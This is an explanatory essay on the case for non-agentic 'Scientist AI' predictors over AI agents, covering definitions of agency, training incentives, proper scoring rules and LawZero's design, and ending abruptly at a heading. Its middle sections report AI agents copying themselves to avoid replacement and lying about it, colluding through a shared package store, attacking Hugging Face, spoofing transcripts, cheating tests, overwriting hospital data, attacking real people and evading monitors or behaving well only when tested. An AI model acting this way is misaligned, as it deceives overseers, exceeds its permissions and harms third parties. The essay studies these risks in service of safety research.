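# Non-agentic AI systems as a route to safety: the case for prioritising them and the main objections

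## What makes an AI system an agent, and what does a non-agentic one do?

An AI agent chooses actions to bring about a result, such as a booked flight, a repaired program or a won game. A non-agentic AI system predicts, explains or answers questions, and nothing in its design or training selects its outputs for their effects. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) observed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that the leading AI companies increasingly concentrate on general-purpose agents. Some researchers think this is the wrong priority. The best known is Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist whose research helped create modern deep learning. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit developing a non-agentic system called Scientist AI.

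### The properties of an agent

Researchers have never agreed on one definition of "agent". *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) lists several in a table. Cristiano Castelfranchi's 1995 definition requires behaviour that is "goal-oriented" toward some state of the world. The software company Salesforce's definition requires only that a system understand and respond to customer inquiries without human intervention, so it would include many helpdesk chatbots. Other accounts grade systems by autonomy. The scale in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) runs from a system that can act only as its principal dictates to one that performs every task without oversight. But autonomy mostly measures how little people are involved, and a program that only answers questions could run unsupervised for years without pursuing any goal.

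LawZero starts instead from decision theory, the study of choice, which defines a rational agent as something that acts as though it had beliefs and preferences and picks the actions that best serve those preferences. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) divides this idea into affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence, and treats each as a matter of degree.

Affordances are the actions and channels of influence open to a system. A weighing scale can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails and execute code. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, a person with locked-in syndrome has no affordances, however intelligent they are. It is hard to remove every affordance from an AI system, because even a model on a sealed computer can affect the world through the people who read its answers.

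Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system favours some outcomes over others and selects its behaviour accordingly. Fornasiere and colleagues' more exact test is whether a system prefers one of two outcomes that are, all else being equal, symmetric. A program that sorts photographs into cats and dogs follows the evidence if its training penalises errors on both animals equally. If its developers count each missed cat as two errors, they build in a very small preference.

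In this scheme, intelligence is the ability to acquire and use knowledge through learning, memory and reasoning. This definition does not specify what the knowledge is for.

Here is how five familiar kinds of system come out.

| System | Affordances | Goal-directedness | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Switches a heater on and off | Favours one temperature over all others | Next to none |
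| Weather model | Produces forecasts | None: its equations do not favour sun over rain | High, in one domain |
| Chess engine | Picks moves on a board | Strong, towards winning | Very high, in one domain |
| Language model fresh from pretraining | Produces text | None as a predictor of text, though its text can imitate people who have goals | Broad |
| Coding agent of 2026 | Edits files, runs programs, often reaches the internet | Strong, towards finishing its task | Broad |

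A thermostat has a goal and acts on it, but it raises little concern because it cannot work out any way of warming the room except the one its makers wired in. A weather model does far more computation but pursues no goal. A language model is harder to classify. As a predictor of text, it has no goal for what happens in the world, but if a user opens with a passage in which somebody is plotting a burglary, the most likely continuation is more plotting. When a program carries out what the model writes, the combination behaves like an agent.

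Fornasiere and colleagues call an entity agentic to the extent that it scores high on all three properties, and they infer that removing any one of them substantially reduces the risk. The 2025 paper went further, arguing that removing one would be enough to mitigate most ways of losing control. LawZero plans to keep the intelligence, limit the affordances and leave out the goals. It targets two properties, although one might be enough, because agency comes in degrees and either change could turn out to be incomplete.

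Engineers can inspect a system's affordances fairly easily by listing the channels they have connected, but nobody can read its goals off the billions of numbers inside a neural network. The case for calling a system non-agentic therefore depends heavily on how its developers trained it.

### What different kinds of training reward

Developers train a neural network by having it produce an output, scoring that output, and adjusting the network's weights, which are its internal numbers, to make better-scoring outputs more likely. They repeat this an enormous number of times. The source of the score is what matters for agency.

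Large language models begin with pretraining on text that people have already written. The network reads a passage up to some point and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. If the passage reads "she put the kettle" and the next word is "on", the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to "on", which is about 0.7 for a probability of 50% and about 4.6 for 1%. Because the text is fixed in advance, the network's outputs cannot change what the next word is, so next-token pretraining does not reward a system for the effects of its outputs.

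A network that reproduces human text can still reproduce goal-directed behaviour, because the people who wrote the text were trying to persuade, sell, comfort or win, as Bengio explains in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026).

After pretraining, the model learns by trial and error through reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more common. Bengio distinguishes several uses of it. In training for reasoning, the model writes out intermediate steps before answering a problem with a checkable answer, such as a sum. The reward depends on the answer and not on any event in the outside world, although training does favour whichever intermediate steps lead to success. In agentic training, the model uses software tools or deals with people, and the reward depends on whether it completed the task. This clearly rewards outputs for their effects, such as the changes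 a command makes to files.

Training on human approval also rewards a system for its effects, though this is less obvious. Typically, raters compare pairs of answers, developers train a second model to predict which answer the raters would prefer, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. The reward stands in for a reader's reaction, which is an effect even though no file changes and no money moves. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe the method as one that explicitly rewards outputs for their downstream effects on evaluators' preferences. One familiar result is sycophancy, in which chatbots tend to tell people what they would like to hear, because a false answer that pleases raters can earn more approval than a true one that doesn't.

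Goals can thus enter a system whether or not anyone intends them to. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* calls agency explicit when engineers visibly build it in, for instance with a loop of ordinary code that keeps prompting a model until a task is done. Implicit agency is goal-directed behaviour that training produced and no designer specified. According to LawZero, pretraining introduces it and reinforcement learning strengthens it. The Scientist AI proposal is mostly an attempt to train a capable system without either kind of agency.

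### Priors, posteriors and honest forecasts

If a system is not to aim at outcomes, its training needs some other target. The one LawZero has chosen comes from Bayesian statistics.

A prior is a set of probabilities assigned to competing theories before looking at the data. The Bayesian posterior is the set that results from updating the prior by Bayes' rule, which multiplies each theory's prior by the probability of the data under that theory, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. For example, an observer might start out 90% confident that a coin is fair and 10% confident that it is weighted to land heads 80% of the time. The coin then lands heads three times in a row. A fair coin does that with probability 0.125 and the weighted one with probability 0.512, so the products are 0.9 × 0.125 = 0.1125 and 0.1 × 0.512 = 0.0512. After rescaling, the observer should be about 69%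 confident that the coin is fair and 31% confident that it is weighted.

To predict the next toss, the observer averages the theories' predictions using those weights, which gives 0.69 × 0.5 + 0.31 × 0.8, or roughly 59% for heads. Somebody who adopted only the likelier theory would say 50% and ignore the other theory's prediction. Bengio and colleagues see a safety advantage in averaging. If two theories explain the data equally well and only one predicts that an action will do harm, the average still reflects that risk, whereas a system that settles on one theory may miss it.

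The 2025 proposal gives simpler theories a higher prior, with the probability falling exponentially in the number of bits needed to write the theory down. Real questions have far too many possible theories to list, so it uses a neural network to approximate the average over them. In Bengio and colleagues' 2026 paper, a predictor is "honest" if its answers depend on its prior, its range of possible models and its data, but not on what the answers will cause. An honest predictor can still be wrong, because its posterior is only as good as those inputs.

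One test of a forecaster is calibration, which means that rain should fall on 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Calibration is worth having but easy to achieve. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

A scoring rule assigns each forecast a penalty once the outcome is known. The rule is strictly proper if a forecaster expects the lowest penalty only by reporting the probability it actually believes. The idea comes from meteorology, where Glenn Brier set out in 1950 to find a score that forecasters could not improve by misreporting their beliefs (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*). The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where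 the outcome is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose a forecaster's evidence supports a 70% chance of rain. If the forecaster reports 70%, the penalty is 0.3² = 0.09 when it rains and 0.7² = 0.49 when it stays dry, so the expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting either 90% or 50% raises the expected penalty to 0.25, and reporting 100% raises it to 0.30.

The same holds for any probability. If the true chance is p and the report is q, the expected penalty, in the form used in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026), is

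p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q².

This simplifies to (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The second term is the uncertainty of the event itself and doesn't depend on q. The first is zero only when q equals p, so the forecaster minimises the expected penalty by reporting p. Some other sensible-looking rules don't reward honesty. If the penalty were the absolute difference instead of its square, the forecaster above would expect a penalty of 0.42 for honestly reporting 70% and only 0.30 for claiming that rain was certain.

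The argument assumes that the forecaster's report does not affect p. That is a safe assumption for rain, but a published forecast of a bank run can start one. In that case the second term also depends on the report, and a forecaster might lower its penalty by making the event more certain.

Proper scoring rules have two more limits. First, they identify the best possible forecaster, which a trained network never quite is. Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. Second, the honesty they encourage extends only to what the system is predicting. The logarithmic penalty used in pretraining is a strictly proper scoring rule, so it already pushes language models towards honest probabilities, but these are probabilities about text. A model could predict perfectly how often people write that the Moon landings were faked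 without giving us any evidence about whether they were.

### Tools, oracles and predictors

Several proposals for AI that does not act have accumulated over the years, and their names are easy to mix up.

A tool AI computes and displays information or options and leaves any action to people. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, popularised the idea in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI. His example, reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps, which plans routes better than a person and has no "utility" to maximise.

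An oracle is an AI that only answers questions. In much of the older work on oracles, the system was a fully formed superintelligence that might have its own goals and would have to be contained. LawZero hopes instead to train a system that is highly unlikely to develop preferences.

A predictor is narrower still. It takes a question and returns a probability, or a distribution over answers. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a predictor given the statement "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" returns 0.05, which is meant to be the chance that the statement is true. A language model instead assigns probabilities to which words come next.

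LawZero's proposed system, Scientist AI, is built around a predictor trained to explain data and to have no preferences about outcomes. Ordinary code outside the predictor decides which questions to send it and whether to release its answers.

### The claim and the objections to it

The dispute is about priorities, since someone can think predictors are useful and still doubt that they deserve effort now going into agents. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed non-agentic AI as a core building block for further advances and hoped to persuade researchers, developers and policymakers to favour that path. They also expected that others might build agents anyway, and offered Scientist AI as a check on those agents' actions. By October 2026 the appeal was blunter. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) asked researchers at those companies to leave, and reported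 that Canada and Germany had committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work.

Critics have four main objections. A prediction can change the world it describes, which might give a predictor a way to steer events. A sufficiently capable predictor might also acquire goals during training, even though nobody rewarded it for having any. A predictor can become part of an agent if a program repeatedly queries it for an agent's next action and carries out the answer, so some people doubt that the line between predictor and agent is real. Finally, agents may outcompete systems that leave the acting to people, because they are more capable and more useful. The essayist Gwern made this case against tool AI in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*.

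## Why do some researchers want effort moved from agents to predictors?

The case for moving effort rests on five premises.

1. Almost any goal makes self-preservation and resources useful.
2. Training an AI system to imitate people, or rewarding it for their approval, gives it goals that nobody chose.
3. Such goals are hard to detect, because models can recognise tests.
4. Much of the benefit of AI comes from understanding the world, which does not require goals.
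5. When the stakes are catastrophic, a safer path deserves serious investment.

The premises about goals give reasons to worry about agents, but on their own they would support not building advanced AI at all just as well as they support building predictors. The argument for predictors therefore also depends on the premises about benefits and investment.

### From tool AI to Scientist AI

The argument predates today's language models. When Holden Karnofsky proposed tool AI in 2012, part of its appeal was that people could check a plan before anyone carried it out. If asked how to cure cancer, a tool would return a plan and its justification, and users could reject the plan if it involved harming patients. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute Karnofsky was criticising, replied that making such a powerful tool safe would not be much easier than making an agent safe.

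In the same year, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published *Thinking Inside the Box*, a paper on how to control and use an oracle. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

By February 2025, when Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, researchers had begun to catch language-model agents deceiving people in experiments. In a talk that spring, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) argued that a system can deliberately cause a catastrophe only if it has both the capability and the intention. He thought it unlikely that anyone would stop capabilities from growing, so he focused on changing systems' goals to remove the intention. He compared systems trained by current methods to an actor who imitates or pleases people, and wanted to train one more like a psychologist, who explains them.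 In *Introducing LawZero*, he added that a psychologist can study a sociopath without behaving like one.

### Why almost any goal favours staying switched on

Staying switched on helps an agent with most tasks, as do money, computing power and information. Researchers call these instrumental goals, meaning goals that are useful for reaching other goals. Suppose an agent has to finish a long calculation. It has a 90% chance of finishing if it keeps running and no chance if somebody switches it off, and there is a 20% risk that somebody will. Its overall chance is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, and disabling the off switch would raise that to 90%. The same calculation applies if the task is to cure a disease or sell shoes. Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom developed this argument well before modern chatbots existed.

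A reinforcement learning system that maximises reward could get more reward by seizing the mechanism that delivers it and then protecting that mechanism from interference. Bengio and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne that this strategy is optimal wherever it is feasible.

The condition "wherever it is feasible" matters because the agent in the example must be able to work out that it might be switched off, and must have some way of preventing that. Tampering must also be worth the risk. If people would cancel the calculation on discovering the tampering, and the chance of discovery were above 20%, the agent would do better to leave the switch alone. An agent that depends on people therefore has a reason to cooperate with them. Bengio and colleagues accept this, but they expect such cooperation to last only while power is reasonably balanced.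 During that time, an agent with conflicting goals would do best to appear aligned, so good behaviour from a weak agent is poor evidence of how a strong one would behave.

There is some experimental evidence of self-preservation. Bengio describes a test by Apollo Research, a company that evaluates AI for deceptive behaviour, in which a model found files stating that a new version would replace it. In its written reasoning, it planned to copy itself into the new version's place, and it then ran the command to do so. When a person asked what had happened, it claimed not to know. The researchers had arranged the situation, and no model actually escaped.

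This premise still holds if limited to capable planners with enough freedom to act. It covers which goals would be useful to such a system, but doesn't establish whether ordinary training produces systems that pursue them.

### Do imitation and reward create goals that nobody chose?

Imitation is the harder half of the second premise to test. Bengio calls it a plausible hypothesis that models absorb people's drives, including the drive to survive, from human-written text. But the agents that companies sell are trained with both pretraining and reinforcement learning, so their misbehaviour could come from either. Even LawZero's collaborators do not treat imitation as equally dangerous in every respect. Michael Cohen, who co-wrote the group's 2025 and 2026 papers, also wrote *Imitation Learning Is Probably Existentially Safe* with Hutter. The claim in that title is about human extinction, so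 it could be true even if imitation passes on some unwanted habits.

The evidence that training with rewards can go wrong is stronger. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. In goal misspecification, the developers reward something slightly different from what they want. In goal misgeneralisation, they reward the right behaviour, but the system learns a different goal that produces the same behaviour during training and different behaviour later.

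*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) gives an example of a misspecified reward. The researchers trained language models to change people's beliefs and rewarded only the size of the change. Misaligned behaviour increased substantially because the reward did not distinguish honest from dishonest persuasion. Explicit guidance on strategy and a reward that took alignment into account made the models better behaved and more persuasive.

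*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses the incentives when an agent earns reward for completing a mission and loses some when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. For illustration, suppose an agent succeeds 20% of the time within the rules and 90% of the time by breaking them. It gains one point for succeeding and loses one for getting caught, and the monitor catches 30% of violations. Following the rules earns 0.2 points on average, while breaking them earns 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. The monitor would have to catch more than 70% of violations for following the rules to earn more. Baum points out that further training can also make the agent better at evading the monitor, which increases the average reward for breaking the rules.

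If the task is impossible within the rules, honest effort gets no reward and the incentive to break them is even stronger. Something close to this happened in July 2026, when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a string of data, called a flag, as proof. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. OpenAI had intended to isolate the agents from one another, but some discovered they could leave messages in a shared store of software packages.

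Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which draws on more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts. Agents had set up a message board that roughly 1,200 of them used, and about 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But they assumed in their reasoning that the scorer would also read their transcripts to see how they had obtained it, so they looked for ways to fool that check. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR understands, OpenAI had never implemented the check, so the flags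 alone would have been enough.

The transcripts were so long that the investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They also acknowledge that their data was missing a small fraction of the relevant activity.

In his September 2026 analysis of the year's incidents, Bengio hypothesised that this kind of collaboration follows from training on reward, since agents with overlapping goals do better if they communicate. He also suggested that larger models with longer training search more effectively for ways to reach their goals, so he expects such behaviour to become more severe as capability grows. METR's findings fit these hypotheses fairly well, but some agents risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments to gather information for the others, which is odd for an agent that simply maximises its own score.

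The incident also suggests a correction to the second premise. OpenAI chose the goal of passing the benchmark, but nobody chose the attack. The trouble came from agents working towards a score for completing a task, not from rewarding human approval, so "rewarding outcomes of any kind" describes the hazard more accurately.

A second incident occurred between 25 and 28 July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute, a government laboratory, ran cybersecurity challenges with the models' safety filters off and access to the live internet. In 10 of 122 attempts, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, according to the Institute's account in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks*. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In one case, the model submitted malicious code to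 a software project and created fake accounts to put pressure on its maintainer. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes the Institute's technical paper as reporting that these actions failed and caused no known harm.

These failures were severe, but critics can explain them without assuming that the models have lasting goals of their own. *Deviant Machines* (2026) compares rival explanations and finds that several fit the record. Reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the intended task, accounts for much of the Hugging Face attack. Poorly specified permissions and faults in the software around the model could explain why agents crossed boundaries in the Institute's test.

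Controlled experiments give the critics some support. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), coding agents faced a test that contradicted the written specification. Five models cheated in 88% of the relevant episodes, while two Claude models followed the specification without any prompting. The researchers then added one sentence stating which instruction took priority. After that, the agents cheated in none of 280 episodes, and in 279 they left the test failing and reported the conflict. If a persistent hidden goal had caused the cheating, one added sentence probably would not have stopped it.

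Clear instructions are not always available, though. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compares agents ordered to reach a target with agents given only an incentive to reach it. The model Qwen3.6-27B reported that a hospital had missed its patient satisfaction target when it was under orders, but when it had only an incentive, it overwrote the patients' scores until the hospital passed. The paper suggests that an explicit order can make the conflict with the rules obvious enough for the agent to refuse, while an incentive makes the conflict less obvious.

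Researchers have also looked for a more general interest in reward. OpenAI calls a model reward-seeking if it represents whatever is grading it and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. The company reports that versions of several frontier models, saved partway through training, reasoned explicitly about what the grader wanted. In related work with Apollo Research, it took models at different stages of reinforcement learning and gave them synthetic documents describing what the grader and another authority, such as users or the law, each liked. The researchers then tracked whom the models came to favour. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the study on the open model Olmo 3, which did not find the effect. This is a reason not to assume that reinforcement learning automatically produces reward-seeking, though one failed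 replication on a different model does not refute the original study.

The second premise therefore holds for reward, but only in a limited form. Rewarding outcomes can produce harmful behaviour that no designer intended, and it probably did so in 2026. The claim that imitation alone instils dangerous goals has much less support.

### Can tests reveal such goals?

Testing can miss a model's bad goals if the model behaves well only when it is likely to be observed. Baum argues that an agent that can tell alignment training from task training can learn to respect safety rules only during alignment training. It may then answer questions about the rules very well but ignore them while carrying out a cyberattack.

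In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that when it replayed its July scenario, telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. Yet when asked separately, the model often said that attacking would be harmful.

Agents may also interfere with the records that people use to check them. At OpenAI, agents researched how to edit or delete their own transcripts and found a way to make it look as though they had run a different command. METR found successful spoofing in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all of it small in scale. However, many agents wrote in plain language that the attack was outside the scope of their task, and investigators could read this once they had the transcripts. These agents had not hidden their aims well, but OpenAI's monitoring had still failed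 to stop them.

The most encouraging evidence is that newer models behave better in some tests. Newer Claude models attacked less often when the Institute replayed its scenario with them. Anthropic also tested its next model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an enclosed environment for running software). Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

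Those are large improvements, and they count against any simple claim that agents get worse as they become more capable. But the newer models also said more often that they might be in a test. Suppose a model misbehaves 30% of the time when it does not detect a test and never when it does. If it detects nine tests in ten, its measured rate will be 3%, the same as that of a model that misbehaves 3% of the time everywhere. Nobody has shown that Mythos 5.2 is like the first model, but test scores alone can't rule it out. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) raises the same concern about penalising misbehaviour, which can favour models that hide it over models that have stopped.

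METR reviewed Anthropic's own assessment of these risks in October 2026. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from its models low as of July, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. METR gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training, and it was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

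So the third premise holds as a claim about what tests can prove. It doesn't establish that current models have dangerous goals that tests miss, and treating good test results as further evidence of concealment would make that idea impossible to refute.

### How much of AI's value needs an agent?

Bengio and colleagues propose that a Scientist AI could be used to help scientists form and test hypotheses, to check the actions that other AI systems propose, and to assist research on how to build more capable AI safely. They argue that none of these uses requires the system to have goals of its own. A system can predict even what an agent will do without being an agent itself.

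Designing experiments is a good test of the claim because it looks like a job for an agent. Suppose two theories of a disease are equally likely and a laboratory can run only one experiment. Experiment A has a 50% chance of a positive result under either theory, so its result would not help the scientists choose between them. Experiment B has a 90% chance of a positive result under one theory and 10% under the other. Settling which theory is true takes one bit of information, and B supplies about 0.53 bits on average. A predictor only has to supply the probabilities. Ordinary code can do the rest of the calculation and recommend B, and the scientists decide whether to run it.

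However, somebody still has to carry out the experiment, and much of what people pay for in AI is having tasks carried out. Customers of a coding agent, for example, value a repaired program more than an accurate explanation of the bug. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that many human tasks require agency. They also cite an estimate that human-level AI would be worth about 10 quadrillion dollars. That potential value is one reason companies keep building agents, but the estimate does not separate out how much of it comes from understanding.

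People could also use a system without goals to do harm. Somebody could ask it how to build a weapon, and a more accurate predictor would be more useful to them. The 2025 paper therefore calls for security measures, technical guardrails and regulation alongside the change in design.

The fourth premise holds as long as it claims "much" rather than "most", because forecasting, diagnosis and scientific explanation are valuable and do not require an AI system to pursue outcomes.

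### What the precautionary principle can justify

Bengio and colleagues base the last step of their argument on the precautionary principle, the idea that people should be cautious when a possible harm is extremely severe and its likelihood is unknown. Governments and scientists have applied it to research that makes pathogens more dangerous and to proposals for altering the climate. Bengio and colleagues add that, in recent surveys, many machine-learning researchers put the chance of catastrophic outcomes from superintelligence above 10%.

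People who build agents have expressed related worries. In September 2026, OpenAI said the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer" (quoted in Slashdot, *OpenAI Admits Six More Instances of AI Models Acting Deceptively*, 2026). METR judges the risk to be low for now because capabilities are limited, but there is still a case for precaution. If limited capability is the main protection, that protection will weaken as models improve, and work on an alternative that takes years to develop has to begin before anyone needs it. Because the timing is uncertain, LawZero plans to pursue short-term and long-term projects in parallel, so that some improvement on current methods should be ready whenever dangerous capabilities arrive.

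The precautionary principle does not determine which precaution to take. It could equally support slower development, better monitoring of agents or a ban on superintelligence, and it applies to untested predictors as well as to agents. The fifth premise is hard to reject as worded, since it requires only serious investment in a safer path. Bengio now recommends moving researchers away from work on agents, which also assumes that their effort would reduce more risk elsewhere. That depends on whether anyone can build a capable predictor that really has no goals, and on whether people would use it.

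## How would a predictor be trained so that it has no goals of its own?

Bengio expects unwanted goals to enter AI systems through imitation and through reward, and LawZero's design tries to block both routes. Developers would address imitation by rewriting the training text to separate what people have claimed from what they have measured or proved. They would address reward by training the predictor only to explain existing data, and would never use the effects of its answers as a training signal. In spring 2026, Bengio told 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit with a podcast, that only the data processing and the training objective need to change, so developers could keep today's network architectures and most of today's training methods.

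### How a false sentence enters the training data

In ordinary pretraining, each copy of a sentence such as "The Earth is flat" makes a language model a little more likely to produce it. Fornasiere and colleagues point out that if the internet filled up with pages containing that sentence, a model trained on them would claim that the Earth is flat unless its developers corrected it afterwards, and every extra copy would make the correction harder.

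LawZero would rewrite the page before training, a step it calls contextualisation. The new record might read: "A post on this website, dated 3 May 2025, stated that the Earth is flat." This is true even though the original sentence is false, because somebody did post it. Bengio used the older name "truthification" in a November 2025 talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*. The shape of the Earth is then a latent variable, meaning that the record does not settle it and the system has to infer it.

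Every record must be either a factual observation or a communication act. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a program that somebody has run, or a proven statement. Anything else is a communication act, recorded with details of who said it, where and when. This format also works for text that is neither true nor false. For example, Bengio and colleagues (2026) would turn "Hello!" into a record that Yoshua Bengio said "Hello!".

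The two kinds of statement have different syntax, roughly "X is true" and "someone wrote X". People can then use the factual form to ask, for example, whether the Earth is flat, rather than what a typical writer would say about it.

LawZero adds a rule because the syntax alone does not make the system estimate whether a claim is true. Whenever the system tries to explain a record in which someone claimed X, "X is true" must be among the possible explanations, and the predictor must give it a probability. Bengio (2025), in *A Safety Case for the Scientist AI*, expected latent variables of this kind to provide more training signal about claims that the data rarely or never settle directly.

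The predictor also needs to consider other explanations for the posts, because repeated claims could otherwise cancel out strong evidence. Suppose satellite measurements and other evidence put the odds at a million to one against a flat Earth, and each flat-Earth post is twice as likely to appear if the Earth is flat. If the predictor treated the posts as independent evidence, 20 of them would multiply the odds of a flat Earth by 2²⁰, or about a million, and leave it undecided. But the posts may have a common cause, such as a community whose members repeat the claim to one another. Once the predictor is confident that this community exists, another post from it is about equally likely whatever shape the Earth is, so the post barely changes the odds. The source and date on each record should make such communities easier to find.

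LawZero goes further and says that a predictor trained on contextualised data never learns to imitate the goal-directed patterns in human writing. This seems too strong, because Bengio and colleagues argue that a good enough predictor could still do what a language model does. For example, someone could give it the words "she put the kettle" and ask for the probability that the author's next word was "on". To answer well, it must have learned how people write, including how they write when they are plotting something. Contextualisation is meant to change how the system answers factual questions, but the network still contains the knowledge needed for imitation.

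### The predictor and the Explainer

In the paper's notation, Q(y | x) is the probability the predictor gives to statement y in context x. The predictor is trained to match the Bayesian posterior P(y | x, data), which its network can only approximate.

Bengio and colleagues require a training objective, J, that is zero when Q matches the posterior on every question and positive otherwise. They don't give a specific formula for J. Nobody can calculate the posterior, so training cannot compare Q with it. Training can instead check Q against the records in the dataset and check whether Q's answers are consistent with one another.

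The second check involves another trained component, the Explainer, which proposes statements that might help to answer a question. Q then judges how likely each statement is. For example, suppose a local newspaper reports that a bridge is closed, and the Explainer proposes "the reporter checked this with the council". Q gives that a probability of 70%. It gives a 90% chance that the bridge is closed if the reporter checked and a 40% chance if not. The averaged answer is

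0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75.

This applies the law of total probability. If Q gives 60% when someone asks directly about the bridge, at least one of its numbers must be wrong. Training can penalise the mismatch even if nobody finds out whether the bridge was closed, so it could improve Q's answers to questions that the data doesn't answer.

The direct answer is fast but may be inconsistent with the predictor's other beliefs. The averaged answer takes longer because the Explainer may propose several sets of statements, and Q has to evaluate them all. In mathematics, the Explainer might propose a proof sketch, and Q might become more confident in a conjecture after evaluating the steps. People can also inspect the statements as a record of the reasoning.

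Fornasiere and colleagues, who call the Explainer a generator, argue that it doesn't have to be as trustworthy as Q. They compare this to proof systems in computer science, where a limited but reliable verifier checks the work of a powerful, untrusted prover. How well the comparison holds depends on how consistent Q is. If Q satisfied the law of total probability exactly, every choice of explanations would give the same average, and a misleading Explainer could not change the answer. If Q is inconsistent, the answer depends partly on which explanations the Explainer chooses.

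### Why its confident answers should be accurate

Bengio and colleagues argue that, with enough data and computation, people could rely on the predictor when it is confident. They call this property epistemic caution. With a tolerance of 0.1, for instance, the predictor fails if it gives a probability above 95% when the posterior is below 90%, or below 5% when the posterior is above 10%. They prove that such failures become vanishingly rare as training continues.

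The proof is short because one of its assumptions leads almost directly to the result. Each failure in this example requires a gap of more than five percentage points between the predictor and the posterior. The paper assumes that training eventually makes gaps of that size rare on the questions people ask, so failures must become rare too. The proof doesn't establish how much data or computation this would take, and it concerns agreement with the posterior, which can itself be wrong.

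Many important questions, such as whether a new drug will harm a particular patient, can't be answered with certainty in advance. Bengio's solution is to ask about the probability itself. The statement "the posterior probability of harm is between 90% and 95%" is either true or false once the prior and the data are fixed, so the argument about confident answers applies to it too. He accepts that the network's output may leave out information it has computed, and may be "unknown" when a more informative answer was possible. He thinks this is tolerable for a safety check, because people can refuse to go ahead when the answer is uncertain.

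### Keeping consequences out of the training signal

Even with good data and an honest target, a network might pick up goals during training. LawZero would start from random weights, and Fornasiere and colleagues argue that a random network has no coherent goals because a persistent goal takes many coordinated choices, which are unlikely to arise by chance. They also consider the target, the posterior, free of goals, so they concentrate on the training in between.

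The proposed safeguard is consequence invariance, which means that training never favours a predictor because of what its outputs cause after release. This applies to the training objective, the rule for updating the weights, and the choice of which saved version of the network to use. For example, it clearly rules out rewarding a system for getting a flight booked.

Developers also have to choose between versions of a predictor using the fixed dataset, rather than their accuracy after release. If they released ten versions to different groups of users and kept the one with the most accurate forecasts, a version could do well by influencing events so that its forecasts came true. The developers would then have selected it for steering events. Training must not reward the predicted effects of an answer either, because a network that could anticipate those effects might learn to favour answers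 with useful results.

The predictor can still learn to answer questions about consequences, such as how many customers would withdraw their money from a bank if the predictor published a warning about it. Training can penalise the predictor when its estimate differs from the posterior, but cannot penalise or reward it for the withdrawals. Code outside the predictor may use the estimate to decide whether to release the warning.

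Events after release can also be added to a larger dataset for a later training run, as long as they are included as ordinary records. The requirement, as written, may leave a gap because it covers only the training process for one predictor. A company might run that process correctly several times, drop the designs whose answers lost it customers, and build on the others. Over the years it would be selecting predictors for their effects, even though no single run had done so.

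Bengio and colleagues suggest one way to build the separation into the training objective. One part of the objective would train the predictor's explanations on existing data. Another would train its forecasts using those explanations, without adjusting the explanations in response to forecast errors. Those errors then couldn't push the system towards explanations that happen to have convenient effects. The paper does not establish whether this is enough to meet its formal definition of consequence invariance.

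### The formal definition

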